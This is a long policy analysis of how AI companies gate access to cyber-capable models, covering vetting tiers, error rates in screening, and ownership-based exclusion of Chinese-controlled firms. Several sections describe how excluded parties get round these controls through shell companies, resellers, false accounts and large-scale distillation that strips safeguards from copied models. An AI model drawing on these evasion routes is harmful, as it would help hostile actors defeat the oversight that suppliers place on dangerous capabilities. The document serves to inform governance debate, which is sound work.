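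In August OpenAI split the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Daybreak Blue offers the company's flagship models with some security controls disabled. Members of Daybreak Red may also do offensive work, with a model trained for it.

OpenAI also restricts some models outside cybersecurity. In April it offered GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, only to selected "trusted" users, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026).

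Anthropic moved towards an application process in October, when it opened its Mythos models to security professionals who pass its verification programme. Glasswing's members went straight to the highest of the programme's three levels and did not need a new review for current models.

### From application to withdrawal

The twelve-person testing firm from the last section, whose founder campaigns against AI regulation, could now apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, describes the three levels.

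| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
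| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

The firm's business is breaking into networks, so it needs Red Team Access. An administrator applies once for the whole firm and cannot edit or cancel the application after submitting it.

Anthropic then checks who is applying. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the administrator has a government photo ID ready. An individual applicant may also have to take a live selfie.

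For the stated purpose, the firm describes its security work and how it will use Claude; the page has no questions about the founder's opinions. The firm supports its description with one proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. If it has none, it can instead provide four things: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.

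The firm must also attest that it has protections such as background checks, company-controlled devices and logins that resist phishing. Anthropic cares about these because someone who steals an honest tester's password can use the model without being vetted.

Approval covers only the firm's own systems. The firm needs a second approval to test clients' networks, which is its whole business. Clients may receive only finished reports that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic can remove the firm from the programme if it serves clients without the second approval.

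Once the firm is using the model, Anthropic normally keeps the data and has people review automated warnings. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work. OpenAI warns that it may limit access where it keeps no records, or where a customer uses the model through another company's platform and OpenAI cannot see who is asking.

Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. That is better than the early October wording, which named no such condition, but Anthropic alone still decides whether a violation happened. A rejected applicant keeps the ordinary models and can apply again after seven days.

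### What applicants cannot find out

OpenAI's help page for Daybreak lists four factors: identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor has little to do with whether an applicant is dangerous. A company that protects a thousand hospitals scores better than one that protects a single bakery, though both may be equally honest. A supplier with limited places may sensibly start with the applicants who will do the most good, but it should tell the bakery's security firm that it is waiting for a place, so that the firm doesn't take the rejection as a judgment of its honesty.

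Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, an organisation might not get access if its main business was not defensive work or if Anthropic could not confirm its identity. Anthropic also considered whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access, and it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. A later version omits these factors and focuses on which documents to provide. If Anthropic still uses those factors, a firm could supply every document and be refused for a reason that is no longer on the page.

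Compelled access is a serious risk, but a firm cannot change its country's laws, and it can respond to the concern only if it knows about it. For example, it might offer to let staff use the model only from an office abroad.

Both companies also keep some members' names secret. Anthropic declined to identify the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). OpenAI would not name the organisations that first got Astra's full cyber capabilities, but said they included the US government and companies in its trusted access programme (Fortune, 2026). The companies have a decent reason for this secrecy, since a public list would tell thieves whose accounts to steal. That doesn't explain why suppliers also leave out totals, which wouldn't help thieves. Anthropic's help page gives no number of applicants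 or rejections.

People who lose access may not learn why either. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user wrote that his access vanished a day after the welcome email. In another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user reported losing his on 19 August and then seeing a message that his identity could not be verified or that his account was ineligible. Both reports come from the users themselves, and the cause may have been an ordinary fault. But the message is equally consistent with a fault, a failed identity check and a deliberate exclusion, so the user cannot tell whether to wait, send a clearer photograph or complain.

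### Invitation or application

A supplier can invite the company that maintains a widely used operating system and start the same week, while an application scheme takes longer because it needs forms, reviewers and a queue. According to Anthropic, Glasswing's first members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so a delay of several weeks would have used up much of the defenders' head start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary.

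A short list is also easier to secure. With 50 members, a supplier can inspect each one's security arrangements and telephone someone about unusual account activity. But even a short list of organisations can include many people. A large bank may have hundreds of security staff, any one of whom could leak access. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users address this risk more directly than a short list of famous companies does.

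When a developer grants access by invitation, outsiders can't tell whether it chose for good reasons or bad ones. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A company with a lobbyist, or a friend at Anthropic, presumably had an advantage over one without. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and all three sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They run so much of the world's software that any sensible list would include them, so their inclusion is not evidence of favouritism. But for a less obvious choice, such as one of two competing security vendors, an outsider would have no way to judge whether favouritism played a part.

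OpenAI objected to this approach a week after Glasswing began. It wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it would automate over time. This is a good argument for published rules, but OpenAI slightly overstates the case for its own scheme. It wrote the criteria itself, and one of them, "ability to strengthen the ecosystem", is hardly objective. It too began by offering its most permissive models to small groups it had selected.

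Inviting partners therefore makes most sense in the first weeks of a new capability, when few defenders have it and speed matters most. After that, the supplier has had time to write rules. Anthropic took six months to open Mythos models to applicants. It had said in April that it needed better safeguards first, which explains some of the delay, but it could have published its criteria for choosing partners without waiting for them.

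### Who is left out

Small testing firms can meet Anthropic's evidence rules, but a firm less than a year old will fail the one-year requirement unless it has an accreditation or a published finding. Individuals can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are. The rules help screen out criminals, who can register a company in an afternoon but will find it harder to fake a year of satisfied clients. But they also protect established firms from new competitors, so Anthropic should offer another way to qualify, such as a supervised trial on a test network.

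Many small organisations don't need direct access to the model, however. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Enterprise customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model instructions. Anthropic argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because a criminal can't steer the model towards an attack. A clinic could get similar protection through its security vendor without either having to qualify as a team of professional hackers. The arrangement still relies on customers scanning only code they own, since a list of flaws in someone else's program would help an attacker.

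Cost is another obstacle. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to request subsidised access. Applying to OpenAI guarantees neither funding nor admission.

The June expansion largely left out poorer countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of fourteen countries friendly to the United States, including Australia and South Korea. India is the only one that is not rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The list came from one unnamed source and is incomplete. Anthropic said that most of the new members provide critical infrastructure to many more countries, and that it intended to expand much further. A Kenyan bank benefits if an American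 company repairs database software they both use, but it gets no help with software that only Kenyan banks use.

The Digital Rights Foundation, based in Pakistan, raised the same worry about GPT-Rosalind. It asked who decides which users are legitimate and how researchers outside Western institutions will fare. A supplier that identifies legitimate biologists by their email addresses at well-known universities will miss many of these researchers.

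The schemes also don't cover what independent safety researchers study. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that outside researchers and auditors could fall far behind the companies' own staff, who get the best models earlier and with fewer limits. Its author did not expect safeguards to be much of an obstacle, but one researcher replied that cyber safeguards had recently been a "huge issue" for his team's work. Another commenter knew of no scheme for relaxing the limits on AI research itself. Anthropic's cyber programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so it would not help there. Some evaluators get more access by private arrangement. According to the discussion, OpenAI gave METR, which measures what models can do, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards to test before release.

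*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes making third-party access arrangements more consistent. With support from Google, the researchers consulted 39 experts and mapped six kinds of access against seven security risks, including model theft and stolen passwords. An evaluator who only sends questions to a model poses less risk than one who can inspect its weights, so the developer could require fewer precautions. With shared access tiers, evaluators would know what to prepare before asking, and developers could no longer refuse by citing "security" in general terms.

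### How often vetting goes wrong

Published rules don't show how well a supplier vets applicants, since one that rejects a tenth of the dangerous applicants can have the same rules as one that rejects nine tenths. The two companies' announcements do not give the error rates needed to tell the difference. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* does acknowledge that its checks will not prevent all misuse.

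This example uses invented rates. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a restricted model and 100 of them would misuse it. Vetting catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. In the second column, the rates are the same but 10,000 of the applicants would misuse the model.

| | 100 dangerous applicants | 10,000 dangerous applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and rejected | 90 | 9,000 |
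| Dangerous and admitted | 10 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable and rejected | 4,995 | 4,500 |
| All rejections | 5,085 | 13,500 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 1.8% | 66.7% |

In the first case, more than 98% of the rejected applicants would have used the model acceptably. In the second, two thirds of the rejections are correct, although the vetting is no better. The general formula is

share of correct rejections = *dc* / (*dc* + (1 − *d*)*w*)

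where *d* is the share of applicants who are dangerous, *c* is the share of those whom vetting catches, and *w* is the share of acceptable applicants whom it rejects. When *d* is tiny, even a small *w* produces far more mistakes than catches. For half of the rejections to be correct in the first case, the supplier would have to reject fewer than one acceptable applicant in a thousand.

The vetting can be justified even though it turns away about 55 acceptable people for each dangerous one it stops. If the model could help one person shut down a hospital network, and the 55 can do most of their work with an ordinary model, rejecting them may be reasonable. It would not be reasonable for a model that is only slightly better at analysing malware. In both cases a rejected applicant is probably harmless, so the supplier should not pass her name to other companies as a suspect.

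Broad checks of mostly harmless people should therefore have mild consequences, such as a request for more documents. Suppose the supplier gives the 5,085 rejected applicants a second, independent check with the same error rates. It would reject 81 of the 90 dangerous applicants and about 250 of the 4,995 others, so about a quarter of the final rejections would be correct. It would admit about 4,750 acceptable applicants, along with nine dangerous ones whom the first check had caught. The second check must use different evidence, such as a call to a client, because reviewing the same blurred passport again would repeat the mistake.

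Targeted checks raise *d* by concentrating on a group in which dangerous people are more common. The fairest way to target checks is by what applicants ask for. A criminal gains more from a model that writes exploits than from one that sorts security alerts, so a supplier can look more closely at any request for the exploit-writing model, whoever makes it. Anthropic's three levels follow this logic. Targeting by nationality raises *d* only if people of the targeted nationality are more likely to misuse the model.

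Allowing rejected applicants to reapply gives dangerous ones more chances to get in. If a dangerous applicant had an independent 10% chance of passing each time, he would have a better than even chance of getting in within seven attempts. Suppliers can reduce this risk by recording why they rejected someone and asking for new evidence on that point. Anthropic advises people to reapply if something has changed or they have stronger evidence, which is the right principle if reviewers enforce it. Honest applicants can only follow that advice if the supplier tells them what was missing.

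### Proposals for better criteria

Four employees of the American cable company Comcast want public rules for what they call Responsible Advanced Access, which they propose in a paper published by Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. They compare today's access schemes to the early years of computer security, when researchers sometimes published flaws before anyone could fix them and companies treated the researchers as attackers. Shared rules on disclosure later gave companies time to fix flaws and researchers some legal protection.

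They think a framework should answer five questions.

1. Who is eligible?
2. What must participants do in return?
3. In what order should access spread?
4. Who brings the participants together?
5. Who defines the rules, including the penalties for misuse?

Comcast employees favour giving access to organisations whose failure would endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Existing American bodies that coordinate security between government and industry could run the process. Comcast would probably qualify, so it has an interest in who is eligible. But its employees are right that no model supplier knows enough about every power station and telephone exchange to judge alone which ones need help first.

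Under its current programme, Anthropic answers the first question in some detail and most of the second. The answer to the fifth would change most, because Anthropic currently both writes the rules and decides who broke them. Anthropic has shown some openness to handing over part of this work. At Glasswing's launch, it suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be ideal for running such security projects, though it did not say that this body should choose who gets a model.

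Another criticism is that Glasswing made Anthropic a geopolitical actor. States depend on software for elections, tax and defence, so a company that decides who may repair that software first has some power over states. On this view, Anthropic has taken on responsibilities like those in the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which say companies should avoid contributing to abuses. If Anthropic tried to meet these responsibilities by favouring democracies, it would have to decide which governments count as democratic, what to do when an ally starts jailing its opposition, and whom to help in a country with two rival governments. A simpler rule, such as "help credible defenders", leads to the same disputes, because an American company and a small country's security agency may disagree about who is credible.

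The critics would have an outside body write the criteria and an accountable regulator apply them. Their argument is stronger when suppliers are choosing between countries than when they are checking an individual tester's identity. Giving the decision to a government would not make it neutral, either. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government, and says the two are working to make more organisations eligible, both in the US and abroad. A foreign ministry may trust this joint review even less than it would trust a company.

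Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators classify models before anyone vets users. The first tier covers models for learning, which anyone could download and use anonymously. The second covers models for research and development, which would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as the models become more capable. The third covers the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use, under full logging.

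A regulator would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the domain in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest score decides the tier:

*T* = max{*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>domain</sub>, *T*<sub>purpose and safety</sub>}

A developer could not avoid the third tier by calling a powerful hacking model a teaching aid, because the model's capability score would still put it there. Suppliers also could no longer set very different access conditions for similar models.

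The same rule can be too strict. Toh and Jain put any system offered for operational use in aviation in the third tier, so a weak model that sorts an airline's maintenance reports might need the same controls as Astra. Their proposal also classifies models in more detail than it classifies people. They say access to the third tier should depend on legitimate need and organisational responsibility, so a reviewer would still have to make much the same judgment that Anthropic and OpenAI make now. They concede that restricting the best models concentrates power, and that some developers will publish theirs anyway.

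None of these proposals would require suppliers to measure their mistakes, although they could start fairly easily. A supplier could pick a few hundred rejected applicants at random, have an outside reviewer examine them thoroughly, and publish how many should have been accepted. It could also pay testers to apply under false identities and count how many succeed. Neither figure would be exact, since the reviewer can also misjudge people and real criminals may lie better than testers. But a supplier that found it was rejecting one honest applicant in twenty would know that it needed a better second check, and applicants would have evidence of how often it makes mistakes instead of only its assurances.

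## Excluding companies by ownership, and stopping evasion

A supplier may turn away an applicant because of who owns it, even if the applicant has a registered business, satisfied clients and secure laptops. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies controlled from places where it does not sell its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The rule covers, for example, a German car-seat maker with a Chinese parent company.

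Anthropic's terms already barred customers located in unsupported regions. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from those regions kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, so Anthropic extended the restrictions to cover ownership as well as location. They apply to any organisation whose ownership structure subjects it to control from an unsupported region, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

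### Four reasons for one rule

The announcement gives four reasons for the rule: legal compulsion, military use, distillation and competition. Only some of them concern safety.

Anthropic says that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or help their intelligence services, whatever the people at those companies want. Whether this leads to harm depends on what the company has to hand over. If Chinese officials demanded the car-seat maker's chats with Claude about upholstery, they would get only information about upholstery. Access to a hacking model, however, could help them break into computer systems.

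Military use is a more direct safety concern, since Anthropic fears that subsidiaries will build tools that end up with hostile armed forces and intelligence services. Anthropic also cites "broader authoritarian objectives", a much vaguer category that would include tracking dissidents but might also include a good deal of ordinary public administration in China.

Suppliers object to distillation partly for safety reasons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that a model trained on Claude's answers does not inherit Claude's safeguards, and that it can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the answers contain little about either subject. Anthropic did this research itself, and the report only summarises it. If the claims are right, a distilled model could be about as dangerous as a stolen one. But distillation also saves a rival time and money,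 so a supplier would object to it even if the copy were safe.

Anthropic's remaining worry was that Chinese-controlled firms would use its models to compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. This has nothing to do with safety. A Chinese manufacturer that uses Claude to design a better washing machine threatens its competitors' profits but doesn't endanger anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Amodei had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Silicon Valley with an advanced model. Someone can sincerely hold that view on security grounds, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek.

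Anthropic gives its reasons together, so it is hard to tell how far the rule would reach without the commercial one. Safety would support barring a Chinese AI lab's subsidiary and keeping restricted models from any company that a hostile state can give orders to. It would support barring the car-seat maker from a chat product only if the firm might be a front or might pass its access to someone else. Both happen, but Anthropic could look for signs of them, such as a small factory suddenly sending a million requests a day.

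### Counting shares through a chain of companies

The words "directly or indirectly" leave open a question that matters a lot to some companies. If a barred parent in Shanghai owns 60% of company A in Singapore, and A owns 60% of company B in Dublin, does the parent own more than half of B?

One method traces control link by link. The parent owns 60% of A, so it can choose A's directors. Those directors vote A's 60% stake in B, so they can choose B's directors. The parent can therefore in effect give B orders, and B is barred. The other method multiplies the shares. The parent then owns 36% of B (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), which is below the threshold, so B may use Claude. Anthropic's announcement sets the threshold but doesn't specify a method.

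US sanctions practice uses the first method. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the property of any company that is at least 50% owned by sanctioned people. OFAC's *Featured FAQs* explains that a sanctioned person owns shares "indirectly" when he holds them through another entity that is at least 50% his. If the Shanghai parent were treated like a sanctioned owner, all of A's stake in B would count as the parent's, so B would be 60% owned and the rule would cover it.

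Tracing usually catches more companies than multiplying does, though there are exceptions.

| Structure | Traced link by link | Shares multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Parent owns 60% of A; A owns 60% of B | 60%: covered | 36%: not covered |
| Parent owns 60% of A and 60% of C; A and C each own 30% of B | 60%: covered | 36%: not covered |
| Parent owns 45% of A and 10% of B; A owns the other 90% of B | 10%: not covered | 50.5%: covered |

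In the last row, the parent owns too little of A (45%) for A's shares in B to count, although more than half of B's profits would eventually reach the parent.

The right method depends on the rule's purpose. Tracing control is better if the worry is that the parent will order B to hand something over, because control isn't diluted as it passes down the chain. Multiplying ownership stakes would be better if the worry were that the parent will profit from B's use of Claude, because it measures the parent's share of the profits. Anthropic's general clause and its argument about compulsion both concern control, so Anthropic should use tracing. It should also say that it does, since the compliance officer in Dublin has to work out which method applies before she buys anything.

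OFAC's ownership threshold is 50% or more, whereas Anthropic's is more than 50%. Anthropic's percentage test would therefore not exclude a joint venture that a Chinese and a French company own equally, though its general test on control still could.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a similar rule, the Affiliates Rule, for foreign companies owned by firms on its export blacklists. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the stakes of different listed owners, so 30% and 20% make 50%. The rule counts only ownership, so a listed company with a small stake and the right to appoint the board does not trigger it. It also exempts companies in the United States. Anthropic's rule is stricter on both points.

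The Commerce Department has hardly used its version. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs the department's export controls, suspended it for a year in November 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), a second suspension fits a trade truce in which China paused its own restrictions on rare earth exports. The US government evidently values the rule but thinks it can do without it for a while in return for rare earths. Anthropic kept its own rule throughout.

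### A promise that the company cannot keep

The managing director of the car-seat firm might promise in writing never to give Chinese officials access to her Claude account. Even if she means it, the firm's owner can replace her, and the state can give the owner orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret, so Anthropic would probably never hear about such an order. Auditors could confirm that nobody had handed anything over so far, but they couldn't confirm what the firm would do if officials ordered it to.

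This is the best argument for an exclusion based on status, and it does not require accusing anyone of dishonesty. It is also why a good record does not help an applicant much, since ten years without an incident may only mean that nobody has given the order yet.

But other governments give companies orders too. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and a foreign bank could reasonably conclude that an American supplier cannot promise to resist its own government either. Anthropic could answer that it took the US government to court and won most of its case in California. That is a real difference, but it suggests that whether a company can contest an order before an independent court would be a better criterion than the one in the announcement. Anthropic could then explain its list of unsupported regions to a government that wanted to be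 removed from it.

Ownership is also a rough guide to which companies a government can compel. Chinese officials can put considerable pressure on an American company with a big factory in Shenzhen without owning shares in it, because its staff and machinery are within their reach. That company passes the ownership test, while the car-seat maker fails even though it has nothing an intelligence service would want.

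The people affected can do little about the exclusion. An engineer at the German firm can follow every rule for years and still not get an account unless the parent sells its majority stake. Anthropic's announcement mentions no exceptions she could apply for. Excluding her is easier to defend for a restricted model, where a single secret order could do great damage, than for a product that helps her write to customers. The case for excluding her from the ordinary product depends on how often subsidiaries pass on their access.

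### How excluded companies get in

Some excluded companies hide behind a subsidiary. Anthropic believes that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, set up a shell company with no visible connection to it. The shell company sells access to American models but not to MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that MiniMax wanted to collect the American models' answers. A company register would not have revealed the owner. The ownership rule therefore works best against companies that are truthful about who owns them. A monitoring clause has the same weakness, because dangerous applicants will readily sign it.

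Others go through resellers, who buy access in one country and supply it in another. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform serving virologists in unsupported regions, including some at military institutes, and banned the accounts it found. The operator returned within days. That same month Anthropic found a researcher in an unsupported region using Claude to plan work on making bird flu better adapted to mammals. The regional ban had not kept the researcher out, but Anthropic's limits on particular requests blocked this work on all but its weakest models, which by the company's own estimate gave mainly clerical help.

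A reseller's customers may not know whose model they are using. Anthropic says that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, passed some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them and showed them Claude's answers. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, asked whether a man tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. If that is accurate, Claude received the kind of request the ownership rule was meant to keep out, from someone who thought he was using a Chinese product.

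Distillation makes evasion more valuable, because a company that has trained on a model's answers keeps the benefit after the supplier closes the company's accounts. The September 2026 report attributes the following campaigns to five Chinese companies. An exchange is a request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
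| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, or "nearly 200 million" in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. This total combines counts from periods of very different lengths. Alibaba's count is twelve times DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged some 860,000 exchanges a day, about half of Alibaba's daily average if Alibaba was active for the full three months.

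The figure also combines different activities. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its AI research. The figure therefore counts unauthorised use that Anthropic links to these campaigns, and is a poor guide to how much each company's models improved.

Anthropic had published smaller numbers before. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of a combined 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks, in a letter discussed in Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The campaigns may have grown, or Anthropic may have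 gotten better at finding them. All the activity in the table took place at least six months after the ownership rule took effect.

### What the accused companies have answered

Few of the companies have replied to the September figures in any detail. In July, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that its Kimi K3 model's performance came from original changes to the architecture, not from distillation. That denial predates the September report, covers only one model, and does not rule out that Moonshot collected Claude's answers for some other purpose. Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about its delays in November.

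Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the June accusation came out. It contests a separate US decision to label it a "Chinese military company", which it says has "no basis in fact or law", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese labs dispute that distillation explains their progress.

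The fullest defence came from outside the accused companies, from Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He told Chen and Zhang (2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*) that developers everywhere use distillation, and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" to keep China from catching up.

Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique when the owner of the larger model permits it. Its complaint is about false accounts and stolen passwords, which Tian's first point does not address. His second is harder to dismiss, because the ownership announcement does list competition among its reasons. But a company can want to hold back its rivals and also be telling the truth about what they did. (Anthropic's September report later accused SenseTime as well, of buying records of other people's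 exchanges with Claude.)

Outsiders cannot check the figures, since only Anthropic has the logs. Anthropic's account has some support from the US government. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that two days before Anthropic's publication, the FBI and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024. Four of the six are in the table or belong to companies in it. However, Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence. An independent audit of a sample of the logs would be stronger evidence than another official statement.

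If the accusations are true, Anthropic can exclude these companies without the ownership rule. Using thousands of false accounts would be a proven breach, and a much better reason for exclusion than the location of a head office. The ownership rule mainly affects companies that nobody has accused of anything.

### Making intermediaries answerable

After a supplier closes a company's accounts, the company may still be able to buy access from someone else. OpenAI introduced an approval rule for intermediaries in November 2026. Requiring approval lets a supplier ask resellers who their customers are before they start selling, instead of guessing from the traffic afterwards. It also gives legitimate resellers a reason to keep checking their customers, since they could lose their approval if they stop.

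An approval rule has little direct effect on resellers who use stolen passwords, because they will not apply for approval. But it can help a supplier detect them, since an account that behaves like a reseller and is not on the list of approved intermediaries stands out. Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against the whole network instead of closing accounts one at a time. It may also ask for proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale, and it bans accounts that do not provide it.

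Intermediaries that keep no records are a difficult case. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want their requests deleted, but Anthropic found that the virology platform was using such a service to hide what its customers were doing. Refusing to supply any intermediary without records would hurt hospitals. A narrower condition would require intermediaries to know who their customers are, even if they don't keep what those customers type.

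Approval is also harder for small companies than for large ones. A cloud provider already has staff who check customers' ownership, but a two-person company with a homework app does not. The supplier could exempt intermediaries below a certain volume, since nobody can distil much from a few thousand exchanges about homework. It would still have to watch for groups of small accounts that act together.

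### The rule on overseas computing

The US government has concentrated on chips. Chinese companies need a licence to import the most advanced American chips, but until recently they could rent them in data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap.

Under the rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as Iran or Belarus. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold for computing power as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which Reuters puts at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100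 chips.

The Commerce Department's ownership test resembles Anthropic's, and company B in Dublin would presumably meet it, because its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. But the department's rule deals more thoroughly with intermediaries. It "looks through the direct customer", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so it also covers a company that rents the chips to train models for someone in China. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a data centre's refusal to provide enough information about its customers counts as a warning sign. Exporters have to resolve such warnings before they ship anything, so a data centre can no longer safely withhold that information.

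The government's rule is milder than Anthropic's in two respects. It exempts small users, so the car-seat maker can rent a few chips to simulate crash tests without anyone needing a licence. It also doesn't ban larger arrangements outright. Officials will review licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Anthropic could copy both features by letting foreign-owned companies use its ordinary models up to a modest volume and considering exceptions above that.

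The rule controls hardware. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also removes an earlier control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. The Commerce Department had already said it would not enforce the framework that contained this earlier control. Suppliers' own rules therefore matter more for keeping the models themselves from Chinese-owned companies.

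### How much time an exclusion buys

If an open-weight model matches a withheld one after four months, the exclusion delays a company's access to that capability by at most four months, and by less if the company finds a reseller sooner. The delay can still be valuable. For example, a hospital that has been told what to repair can use the time to repair its systems.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months. Later estimates are mostly longer. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind in September, and Epoch found a gap of six to seven months between two particular models, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months if suppliers keep making distillation harder. These figures don't establish that exclusion is working, because they compare different models in different ways and the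 nine months is a projection.

If the gap is growing, the reason may be that Chinese developers are learning less from American models or that they have fewer chips to train on. Little evidence distinguishes these explanations, and most of it comes from the Reuters report of late November.

Two people told Reuters that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One of them said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The new computing rule is unlikely to explain the delay, because it had only just taken effect and data centres already renting out chips had 90 days to obtain licences. The same person expected the rule to push the release into 2027.

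The evidence on Moonshot is mainly a forecast about chips. Moonshot usually takes about six months between major releases, and a person familiar with its operations said the company expected this to stretch to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing. That would put the release of its next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. A second person said that safeguards against distillation had also slowed the company down, but Reuters doesn't say by how much. The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, which is a concrete sign that chips matter.

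| | Withheld models | Withheld chips |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Partly blamed for a release already late in November | Could delay the release into 2027 |
| Moonshot | Has slowed development, by an unstated amount | Could double the time between releases if overseas access ends |

All of this comes from unnamed people, in some cases only one, and neither company confirmed it. Employees of a developer that is behind schedule have a motive to blame Washington or Anthropic instead of their own engineering. Large models are also delayed for ordinary reasons, and GLM-5.5 was to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, the model Z.AI released in its place. Z.AI claims that GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, the delay has so far done little harm to Z.AI's users.

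Even if safeguards slowed these companies down, that does not show that the ownership rule did. The safeguards that Reuters' sources complained about make answers harder to collect and less useful for training. For example, Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, wherever the customer is. None of the sources mentioned losing access because of ownership.

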